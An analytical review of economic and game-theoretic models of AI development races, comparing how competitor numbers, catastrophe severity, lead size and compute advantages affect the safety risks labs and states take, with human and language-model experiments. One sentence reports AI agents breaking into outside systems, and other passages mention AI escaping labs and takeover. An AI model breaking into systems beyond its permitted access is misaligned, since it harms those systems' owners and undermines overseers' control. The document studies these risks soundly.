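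In this model, if one firm credibly commits to going more slowly, the others should slow down too, unlike in some simple prisoner's dilemmas. Merging firms or adding a cautious public project can also help in some circumstances. The effect of limiting computing power depends on the number of firms. When there are few, giving each more resources can make the race safer because they put some of the extra into safety, but when there are too many, it makes the race more dangerous.

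Mattias Polborn, one of the three economists behind this model, had reached the opposite result about the number of competitors when working alone a year earlier. In his 2025 model, the risk is highest with two players, provided that the gain from winning is no larger than the loss from a catastrophe. With the small prize and the more decisive race described earlier, the risk falls from 42% with two players to 32% with five and 21% with ten.

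The difference comes from whose carelessness can cause a catastrophe. In the Armstrong model, only the winner's can, so a team that will probably lose has little reason to be careful. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player can destroy everyone even if it loses the race. A player that loosens its own restrictions therefore bears the full added danger however many rivals it has. But it gains less from doing so when it has more rivals, since a small improvement is less likely to beat them all.

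Polborn's version is closer to AI in one respect, because a dangerous system can escape from a lab that was never going to win. But he also assumes that all the players face the same hidden threshold, so ten equally careful labs are no more dangerous than one. In reality, each lab could make its own mistakes. If five labs each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 23%, and each would have to cut its own risk to about 1% to bring the total back to 5%. Extra competition is unlikely to make labs that much more careful. Gan also tries a version in which each additional lab brings its own danger, and the total risk still rises with each lab up to five.

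A two-team race can also be more dangerous if the loser can cause a catastrophe. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this by counting the loser's safety as well as the winner's. Each state's caution then protects it less, because the other state controls part of the risk. With no information, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, weighting the two states' safety equally raises the probability of catastrophe from 50% to 75%.

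The original model has a further exception. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters far more than risk-taking, adding teams makes a weak and desperate one less likely to win. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. This matters little in practice, since the race was already fairly safe.

It seems more likely than not that fewer competitors would mean less risk, at least among companies in one country. But going from five companies to two would not end the race, and in all these models risk falls most when there is no race.

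### The assumed price of safety

All these results depend on an assumed trade-off between speed and safety. Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that each unit of safety always reduces performance by one unit. If researchers halved that loss, the effect on the race would be the same as doubling μ. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk would fall from 50% to zero if nobody knew anyone's capability, from 67% to 33% if each team knew only its own, and from 67% to 42% if everything was public. Halving enmity would reduce the risk by the same amount in the cases where nobody knows anyone's capability or everything is public. Reducing the performance lost to safety may be easier than persuading governments to fear each other half as much.

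The risk also depends on whether the first precautions slow a team down. Customers want AI that follows instructions, so some safety work makes a product better. Suppose a team could reach a safety level of 0.6 without losing any speed. Two teams with an enmity of 1 and no information would then both stop there, and the risk would be 40% instead of 50%. The improvement is modest because the race still keeps both teams from giving up speed for more safety. Precautions against a rare but total loss of control are probably among those that slow a team down, since customers would seldom notice whether a company had taken them.

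In Gan's model, safety improves with time, and each lab spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on it. If every lab had to spend 25%, the labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. If safety research became more productive instead, the labs would also speed up, which would cancel between 26% and 34% of the improvement. For this reason, he expects the race to continue under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but not speed limits.

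Fudenberg and Koh make the opposite simplification. In their model, safety advances at a steady rate whatever the firms do, and danger arises only when the most capable AI gets ahead of it. This assumption suits laws, international inspections and other preparations that take time regardless of how much a company spends. It fits less well with safety research that needs access to the latest models, because stopping capability work completely might slow that research too.

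Perhaps the least realistic assumption in the Armstrong model is that a team can choose its level of safety, so one that wants a 10% risk gets a 10% risk. Real developers don't know how much danger a given precaution removes, and a team that overestimates its own safety has no reason to slow down until it learns otherwise. If both teams in the basic race aimed for a 50% risk but their precautions removed only half as much danger as they expected, the actual risk would be 75%.

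## Whether a catastrophe that would hit everyone deters racers

A larger prize tends to make racers less careful. Models of AI races differ on whether a larger disaster makes them more careful, even when the winner could not escape it. In some, a bad enough catastrophe gives both sides a reason to stop. In another, rivals launch a dangerous AI just as early when it threatens them with extinction as when it threatens them with a recession. The results differ mainly because the models rest on different assumptions about what one side's restraint would achieve.

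### Why a worse catastrophe may not end a race

In Abraham and colleagues' model, a large enough shared harm turns a prisoner's dilemma between two countries into a trust dilemma. Each country chooses either a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. If either accelerates, both suffer the whole harm.

The table uses the earlier figures, in which a country that speeds up alone raises its chance of winning a prize worth 100 from 50% to 70%. It shows one country's payoffs relative to joint restraint when the shared harm is 25 and, in brackets, when it is 2,500.

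| | The rival keeps to the normal pace | The rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 0 (0) | −45 (−2,520) |
| Accelerate | −5 (−2,480) | −25 (−2,500) |

If the rival keeps to the normal pace, accelerating is a small mistake when the harm is 25 and an enormous one when it is 2,500. If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better than holding back by 20 in both cases, because the rival has already created the danger and holding back would only lower the chance of coming first. A large enough catastrophe therefore deters both sides from starting a race, but once both are racing, neither gains by slowing down alone, however large the harm.

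Restraint is easier to sustain when countries choose repeatedly and can see each other's past choices. Suppose both keep to the normal pace until one breaks away, after which both accelerate for good. The threat to accelerate is credible because accelerating is always the best reply to a rival that accelerates. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the country that breaks away gets one round's head start, worth 2 on average (10% of 20), but brings the shared harm on itself. Restraint therefore holds if the harm is above 2, compared with 20 in a single-round game. At a 50% chance per round, the harm must be above 10, so restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI approaches.

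These figures leave out the money that countries earn on the way to AGI. When Abraham and colleagues include it, restraint becomes harder if the faster developer earns more from its products, as it probably would. The threat also works only if each country can detect a breach before AGI arrives.

### A pause that leaves a chance of winning

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful result: the prospect of a bad enough catastrophe can persuade a country to pause even while its rival races. Each country in their model either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses. A country that pauses develops AI more slowly but can still win, and if it does, its AI is safe. They base the 15% on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

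The states' choices depend on four quantities. The first two are the winner's advantage, W, and the harm from a catastrophe, C, measured against a safe win worth 1. The third is the gap in capability between frontrunner and laggard. The fourth, σ (sigma), measures how much luck affects which state wins. Roussel and colleagues call it technological uncertainty and describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the states always wins.

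These quantities produce four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both states race. In Trust, a joint race and a joint pause are both stable, as in a trust dilemma. In Safe Harmony, only a joint pause is stable. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. Subversion does not arise when the states are evenly matched, and the formulas then give the following borders between the other three worlds.

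| | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all, little luck (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| Smaller advantage, little luck (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
| Winner-take-all, more luck (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |

A pause is easier when winning brings a smaller advantage, because the loser has less to fear. W and C affect the choice only through enmity (e), which equals W/(1 + C). In the first two rows, a joint pause becomes stable when enmity falls below 0.39 and the only stable outcome when it falls below 0.10. A pause is also easier when luck matters more, because speed then helps less. A state that races against a paused rival wins 82% of the time in the first two rows but only 68% in the third.

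Subversion requires a lead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Both race if C is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above about 3.6. Between those values, the frontrunner is far enough ahead to pause, but the laggard still prefers to race.

Safe Harmony has no counterpart in the simple model of Abraham and colleagues, where racing is always the best reply to a race. It exists here because a lone pause lowers the total risk. In the first row, a state that pauses while its rival races still wins 18% of the time, always safely, which reduces the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 12.3%. This reduction is small, and pausing lowers the state's chance of winning by 32 percentage points, so a catastrophe has to be almost nine times as bad as a safe win is good before a lone pause is worthwhile.

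The model treats pausing as perfectly safe, which may make it look better than it is. If a state that paused and won still faced a 5% risk, and the odds of winning stayed the same, the borders in the first row would rise from 1.6 to 2.7 and from 8.9 to 13.8.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium may be closer than people think, because the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite the 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is the weakest part of their argument, because their model depends on C relative to W, and officials who say that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead have raised their estimate of W as well.

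### How the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe has no deterrent effect at all. He models two states in a race that is already under way, each deciding when to deploy an AI whose potential value, V, changes over time. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π, the AI is safe and the first state takes the whole prize. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, and each state loses D. In a winner-take-all race, the payoffs are

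deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The difference between them is πV − I, which doesn't contain D, so each state prefers to go first whenever V exceeds I/π. If I is 10 and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, that threshold is 12.5, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Tan emphasises that the same loss, D, appears in both states' payoffs, but the two need not lose equally for D to cancel. Each state compares its own payoff from going first with its own payoff from coming second, so D cancels as long as the *probability* of catastrophe is the same in both cases. The earlier break-even formula likewise implies that if a rival is certain to build and its AI is exactly as dangerous as the actor's own, the actor should go ahead at any level of enmity.

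Compared with a world in which nobody deploys, which is worth 0, deploying is worthwhile only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 37.5 if D is 100. If V is between 12.5 and 37.5, a state deploys even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If V is 30, for example, deploying is worth −6, but letting the rival deploy is worth −20.

If D rises to 1,000, the top of the region moves from 37.5 to 262.5 while the bottom stays at 12.5. A worse catastrophe doesn't make anyone deploy sooner, but it turns deployments that would have been worth the risk into ones both states would rather avoid. Tan sometimes writes that higher catastrophic *risk* does not deter the race, but in his model this is true only of the catastrophe's severity. If the chance that the AI is safe falls from 80% to 50%, the states wait until V reaches 20, because an unsafe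 AI can't deliver the prize.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. In his nuclear standoff, a state that holds back survives, so waiting is worth 0 and the threshold for a first strike rises with D. With the same numbers, the threshold would be 37.5 or 262.5, exactly the top of the suicide region. The two cases differ in what happens to the state that waits. A nuclear power that expected an attack at any moment would be closer to the AI case, because waiting would no longer keep it safe.

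The suicide region is also a trust dilemma. Suppose V is 30, D is 100, and each state has an even chance of being first if both try to deploy. Joint restraint is then worth 0, deploying alone −6, a joint rush −13 and being left behind −20. Each state would hold back if it expected the other to. As D rises, more values of V produce this trust dilemma. This agrees with Abraham and colleagues and with Katzke and Futerman (2024), who see the whole race as a trust dilemma. Tan is more pessimistic because he takes the rival's acceleration as given, which in effect leaves only the right-hand column of the first table.

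The exact cancellation also depends on each state thinking its rival's AI is as likely to be safe as its own. Suppose each thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 79%. If D is 100, the deployment threshold falls from 12.5 to 11.25, and if D is 1,000, it falls to zero. The prospect of a severe catastrophe then makes each state hurry, because each thinks it is protecting the world from a slightly less safe AI. But if the rival's AI would be one percentage point safer than the state's own, a D of 1,000 raises the threshold to 25. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, so the rival's AI would be safer if the rival deployed even a little later than the state that held back would have. The prospect of catastrophe would then have some deterrent effect.

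### Charging for danger and sharing the prize

The threat of losing its own money might deter the first developer to deploy, even if a catastrophe that would hit everyone doesn't. Tan proposes that developers deposit money before deployment, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond, and lose it if they deploy an AI without independent safety certification. They would pay in advance because no court could collect damages after everyone was dead.

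In the model, a penalty of 2D, twice the damage, makes a state wait until deployment is worthwhile for both states together. If D is 100, the penalty is 200 and the threshold for deployment rises from 12.5 to 62.5. No company or government could deposit twice the damage from a real global catastrophe. Tan acknowledges this and expects the rule to be most useful for severe accidents that people would survive. A smaller deposit would still help, since one of 50 would double the threshold to 25.

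In the formula, the state pays only if its AI turns out to be unsafe, but under the proposed rule it would forfeit the deposit for lacking a certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. Because that forfeit would be certain, the deposit could be much smaller, 40 instead of 200 in this example. Enforcement is a greater problem, because there is no authority above the United States and China to hold their deposits, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage could take its money back.

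Sharing the prize reduces the reason to hurry. To bring deployment to the socially best threshold, the second state would have to receive 40% of the prize if D is 100, and 49% if D is 1,000. If the states split the prize equally, neither would gain by going first. Tan suggests a treaty to share the prize, similar to the windfall clause for companies, but a decisive winner could break it just as easily.

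He also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of extinction, would not slow the race unless it led to measures like these. That follows if the accident only raises estimates of D. But an accident would probably also make people think catastrophe was more likely, which does delay deployment in his model. It could also show each government that the other was frightened, which is useful to know in a trust dilemma. The race could speed up, however, if each government blamed the accident on carelessness and thought only its rival was that careless.

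### What one country's restraint changes

One example can show both the deterrence and the cancellation. Suppose a country is deciding whether to join a race that its rival has already started. The country has no chance of winning if it holds back and an even chance if it races. Winning is worth 1, losing 0, and a catastrophe −C.

If the rival's racing fixes the total risk at 15% whatever the country does, the country's expected loss is 0.15C either way. C then has no effect on the decision, and the country should race even if C is a million. If a second racer instead raises the total risk from 15% to 25%, racing adds 0.1C to the country's expected loss in return for a 50% chance at the prize, and the country should stop once C exceeds 3.75. The limit is 3.75 rather than 5 because the country can enjoy the prize only if there is no catastrophe, which has a 75% chance. The table makes the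 same adjustment and converts each limit into enmity.

| What the country's own racing adds to a 15% risk | Highest C at which it should race | Lowest enmity (e) at which it should race |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No limit | 0 |
| 1 percentage point | 42 | 0.02 |
| 5 percentage points | 8 | 0.11 |
| 10 percentage points | 3.75 | 0.21 |
| 20 percentage points | 1.6 | 0.38 |

Whether a shared catastrophe deters a country from racing depends mainly on whether the country's own restraint lowers the total risk. Abraham and colleagues assume that it doesn't if the rival races, and so does Tan. Unlike Tan, Abraham and colleagues also consider a rival that holds back, in which case restraint prevents the entire harm. They note that their results would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, restraint lowers the risk by about 3 percentage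 points if an evenly matched rival races and by about 12 if it pauses (with σ at 0.1). In Gan's model, each lab takes account of a third of the danger it adds, so the danger partly deters it.

A country that minds a catastrophe far more than a defeat is deterred even if its own racing would add only a little to the total risk. But a country with an enmity of 0.5 should stop only if its racing would add about 28 percentage points to that risk. The threat of catastrophe is therefore least effective against the governments that most dread losing, which are also the most likely to race.

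### Slowing a rival by slowing down

We have assumed so far that the rival races regardless, but it has its own reasons to avoid a catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms can respond to each other's speed. They can avoid all risk by pacing, or moving together along the steadily rising safety threshold.

Suppose development at full speed increases a firm's own profits at a rate of 40% a year and reduces its rival's at a rate of 20%, while safety advances at half of full speed. Pacing together costs each firm 10% a year in profit growth (half of 40% minus 20%). Pacing while the rival races costs 20% (half of 40%), because the rival no longer slows down in return. In the simplest version of the model, the annual risk is constant once the leading AI passes the threshold, and there are three cases:

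- Below a risk of 10% a year, lasting joint restraint is impossible, because each firm would do better to race whatever the other did.
- Between 10% and 20%, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in a trust dilemma.
- Above 20%, pacing is an equilibrium, but unconditional racing is not.

Racing breaks down in the last case because only the most capable AI creates danger. A firm with a lead can make everyone safe until its rival catches up by slowing development to the pace of safety progress. A firm level with a racing rival can't do this, because slowing would give the rival the lead. But a catastrophe would then end the rival's profits too. Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to show that, under some further conditions, a firm can guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing, which limits how likely disaster can be in any equilibrium. Tan's second state has no such protection, because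 it expects the leader to deploy at once.

"High risk" means different things in the two models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a catastrophe costs firms only their future profits, so greater risk means that disaster is more likely, regardless of how many other people would suffer. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about the wider harm would find restraint easier. Faster safety research would also help. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the two limits would fall from 10% and 20% to 5% and 10%, because firms would give up less by staying safe.

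Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, and firms can tolerate less of it when the danger is lower. With the same figures and a discount rate of 25% a year, firms facing an annual risk of 11% will find cheating worthwhile if each sees the other's progress more than about eight months late. At a risk of 15%, they can sustain pacing even with a delay of four years, and above 20% they can sustain it with any delay. Hidden progress therefore undermines pacing most when the danger is only just great enough to justify restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay, though it is hard to imagine China and the United States admitting each other's inspectors to their most secret projects.

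*Racing to Ruin*, the companion paper, assumes that a firm that stops can't start again, which makes stopping first a bigger gamble, though it can still be worth taking. In the paper's main numerical example, a race would end in disaster after one year on average, while two firms that stopped would keep their profits indefinitely. If news of a stop arrived almost immediately, a firm should stop first even if it saw only about a 5% chance that its rival would follow. But when news arrives quickly, a firm also loses little by waiting for the other to stop, so at moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can wreck a plan for both to stop on the same day.

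Tan has a different worry about monitoring. It would calm a race early on by showing that nobody was close to finishing, but near the end, a laggard that could see it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe AI. This is plausible if the laggard cares more about defeat than catastrophe. Otherwise, seeing that the leader had slowed would give it a reason to slow too.

### Which assumption fits AI

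Belief in decisive strategic advantage makes it more plausible that the risk of a shared catastrophe would not deter racers. If the winner could shut down every other project, the danger would come mostly from the first superintelligence, and a country that dropped out would still face that danger.

Even if winning would bring a decisive advantage, a second racer probably adds to the danger, because its AI could escape before anyone has won and its pursuit leaves the leader less time for safety. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that including cumulative existential and systemic risks in a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

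For the United States, the effect of its own restraint on China may matter more. Chinese developers that rely on American models and research would slow down too, and in Gan's model the other labs ease off when one does. Neither point proves that China would slow down, but the risk of catastrophe cancels out only if American restraint doesn't change it at all. In the example above, if restraint lowered the total risk by even five percentage points, that would be enough to deter a country with an enmity of 0.1 from racing.

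## How being ahead or behind changes the risk taken

Belief in decisive strategic advantage might make the frontrunner in a race careful, because it has a lead to protect, and the laggard reckless, because it fears losing. Two of the models above are consistent with this. In the Armstrong model, the leader's safety level rises with its lead (Δ/e when capabilities are public), and Roussel and colleagues found cases in which the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. But states in these models can't wait until they understand the technology better, which a frontrunner with time to spare would presumably do.

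### The frustrated laggard

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be the first to deploy a technology that brings a decisive advantage. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and may rise a level at the end of each period. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without danger. Before that, it can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At level 2, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying either version before level 3 may win the race, cause a disaster that ruins both states, or achieve nothing. Enmity (e) is always below 1, so a disaster is worse than losing.

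In one of their examples, a state's most powerful version of the technology has an 11% chance of causing a disaster at each attempt, and its weaker version has a 1% chance. Suppose the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and an attempt with level-1 technology has a 14% chance of ending the race, in either a win or a disaster. If both use level-1 technology, the leader has a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster. The laggard understands the technology less well, so it has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster.

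That looks like a terrible gamble, but a laggard that waits will probably lose. With these figures, there are three cases:

- If enmity is below about 0.14, neither state deploys anything until it has mastered the technology.
- Between about 0.14 and 0.8, the laggard waits. The race becomes more dangerous if it catches up, because two states are then making attempts before either has mastered the technology.
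- Above about 0.8, the laggard gambles. The race becomes safer if it catches up, because it can then make the same attempt at a 1% risk.

A weaker laggard is less of a threat. If its chance of winning were 1% instead of 3%, it would gamble only if enmity were above about 0.94. A competitor is dangerous when it has some chance of winning but little chance of winning safely.

A capable laggard also makes the leader less careful. If the leader expects the laggard to gamble, it may deploy a riskier version to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. A leader that believes in decisive advantage therefore has a reason to be cautious only while it expects its rival to be cautious too. The motive to end the race first disappears in a variant of the model where a disaster harms only the state that caused it, but the other results still hold.

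In the Armstrong model with public capabilities, close races are the most dangerous. Stafford and colleagues agree when enmity is moderate but disagree when it is high, and belief in decisive advantage tends to make it high. They suggest that when a laggard is ready to gamble, other countries might make the world safer either by helping it catch up or by helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Both are delicate, since giving a hopeless laggard too little help would make it dangerous. Reducing enmity never increases the lowest achievable risk in their model, so they think it may be the better policy.

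Safety research can also raise the total risk. In another of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if its risk is below about 17% per attempt. Between 17% and 20% the laggard can wait, and above 20% the leader can too. An improvement that lowered the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore lead states to deploy when fear had previously held them back. Larger improvements lower the total risk. At high enmity, states tend to deploy the powerful version anyway, so making it safer is more likely to help.

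### When cutting corners wins the race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a simpler race, which later became the basis for experiments. In each round, a developer chooses Safe, which costs money and moves it forward at normal speed, or Unsafe, which is free and *s* times as fast. Developers earn a little in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that always chooses Unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

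When the finish is near and the prize dwarfs the earnings along the way, two thresholds for *p* matter. Two Safe developers share the prize, while two Unsafe ones share it *s* times as quickly but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Both are better off being safe if

(1 − p) × s < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s

The second threshold concerns what an individual developer would choose if its rival were equally likely to be Safe or Unsafe. Choosing Safe earns half the prize against a Safe rival and nothing against an Unsafe one. Choosing Unsafe earns the whole prize against a Safe rival and half against an Unsafe one, three times as much in total, and earns it *s* times as fast. Safe is therefore the better choice only if

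(1 − p) × 3s < 1, or p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as Safe, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, developers who copy the highest earner end up choosing Unsafe, although all would do better if all chose Safe. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that cutting corners is best even for the group, at least when only the developers bear the risk. In a long race, where earnings along the way matter more than the prize, developers can be too cautious.

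The size of the prize appears in neither threshold. Once the prize outweighs everything else, making it ten times larger doesn't change the risk developers take, because a setback would forfeit the larger prize too. The risk they take depends on how close they think the finish is. Believing that a decisive advantage is two years away should therefore affect them much more than believing it is forty years away, however large they imagine it to be.

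In Han and colleagues' study, all developers compete on equal terms. But in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), a few developers have many competitors and most have only a few. This made unsafe choices less common for almost every combination of speed and risk, which suggests that regulators could achieve a lot by influencing the best-connected companies. However, the developers in both studies follow simple rules that ignore who is ahead.

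### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a version of this game online. Each participant represented a company and competed against one other person. Choosing Safe moved a company forward by 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved it 1.5. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of money in that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize equally.

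The winner, or both players in a tie, could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. With a maximum of 60%, for instance, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The table shows each player's expected earnings in a nine-round game (the average length under these rules) and how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

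| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

At a maximum of 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe would almost ruin themselves, yet participants still chose it more than half the time. The fourth column helps explain why. A single Unsafe choice beat a rival who never made one, so a lead of half a step nearly doubled a player's expected earnings. The race was extremely decisive in Emery-Xu and colleagues' sense, meaning that a tiny lead reliably wins. Most real technology races are less decisive.

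Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. Participants were no more careful at a maximum of 90% than at 60%. Their appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. The 10% group, added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often than the other two.

The findings about rivals and position come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest finding, which fits a trust dilemma, is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had done so in the previous round. The odds were about 80% higher in the most detailed statistical model and more than twice as high in a simpler one.

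The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title implies. In the most detailed model, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the model left out each player's first choice. If a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 19% higher odds of choosing Unsafe again. In the simpler models, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more reckless. These results are hard to interpret partly because choosing Unsafe put players ahead, so the leaders included many who liked to take risks from the start. An experiment would have to assign leads at random to isolate the effect of position.

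The rules could also explain any recklessness among laggards. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe without danger and earn more each round. When the maximum risk of a setback was 90%, a player could even expect to earn more by losing on purpose. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player who chose Safe once in nine rounds would finish second and keep about 17 units, while one who matched the rival could expect only 7.

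A laggard in AI development could be destroyed by its own recklessness or the leader's, whether or not it wins. Participants in the experiment faced no disaster that would hit both players, and they were competing for £2. Every group also had the same prize, so the experiment can't show whether people who believe the winner will take everything are more reckless than people who don't. It does suggest that strangers with very little at stake will match a rival's risks even when this will probably lose them most of their earnings.

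### Language models and role-playing games

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven language models in the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. People averaged 56%. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while people adjusted far less.

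The language models differed in how they responded to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When instructed to favour risk, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues think this reversal probably reflects the same problem as in the human data, since players that often choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about equally often when leading (84%) and when last (87%).

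These results are weak evidence of how an AI system would advise a government in a real race. Instructions about risk changed how often the models chose Unsafe by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than position did. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. More capable models would probably do better, but a plausible sequence of moves doesn't prove that a player understands the game.

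Role-playing exercises allow for diplomacy, spying and war, which the experiments leave out. In Intelligence Rising, teams act as governments and technology companies while AI advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 of these games. It describes races as destabilising and reports that players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity was critical, as one would expect if laggards can steal technology they are unable to develop. These findings are facilitators' impressions of games in which players had nothing at stake, so they are more useful for identifying options that a simple model omits than for measuring how often laggards gamble.

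### Can the frontrunner afford to slow down?

If leaders can be careful only when they have time to spare, it matters how much time the United States has. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) works out what America's nine-to-one advantage in computing power would allow, and concludes that the advantage is probably large enough for the country to slow its research while continuing to deploy AI.

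American companies split their country's computing power, so Parrack puts a leading American lab's share at only about 3.5 times that of its Chinese counterpart. Extra computing power also has diminishing returns, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He therefore estimates that the American lab can do research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI. The lab could use some of that advantage for safety work and still keep pace.

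The rest of the computing power could be used to run AI. Suppose China has 1 unit and spends half on research. The United States has 9 units and could match that research with 0.5, leaving 8.5 units to run AI, 17 times China's remaining 0.5. Even if three American companies each spent 0.5 on research, the ratio would be 15. Parrack argues that a country with so many more AI workers could put several defenders against each Chinese attacker, even if the two countries' models were equally good. That is a reasonable argument about cyberdefence and economic output. But having more AI workers would not help much against a rival whose models were far more capable, the situation that believers in decisive advantage fear.

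He adds that pacing might not delay development. After its agents broke into outside systems, OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A steadier pace might have avoided some of those delays, though one company's bad year is weak evidence that going slower generally saves time.

Even a large deliberate slowdown might use up a lead only slowly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of a company's computing power. Their example is a company that now spends 64%. Parrack's two figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, so the cut would about halve the company's speed. An American lab would go from 1.9 times the speed of its Chinese counterpart to about 0.9 times. At that rate, a six-month lead would shrink by little more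 than a month in a year.

American companies plausibly lead Chinese ones by about six months. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) pointed out that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, had a capability score that an American model first exceeded on 23 April. Abu Baker argues that American companies could therefore slow down for a month without an agreement with China.

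If American labs had been doing research almost twice as fast for long, their lead should be growing by several months a year. Yet it is still short, which suggests that either extra computing power speeds up research less than Parrack thinks, or Chinese companies make up the difference by learning from American ones. Larsen and Dean estimate that their limit would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to set up something more durable.

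### Pooling, smuggling and theft

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail: China might pool its computing power when the United States can't, export controls might fail, or the United States might misjudge its lead and fall behind.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can pool enough chips for one lab to match the Americans. China had enough to match training runs on about 100,000 chips, and possibly to keep up as American companies moved to clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. But CSIS expected that training a single leading model would take millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continued.

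China can also gain only so much by pooling its computing power. If the United States has nine times as much, any American company with more than a ninth of the US total would have more than all of China combined.

That ratio depends on export controls. Anthropic has described two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens its controls, stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, and keeps its advantage. In the other, it does neither and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competition, but its basic point is sound, because a government that slowed its own research while selling its rival the chips to go faster would soon lose its lead.

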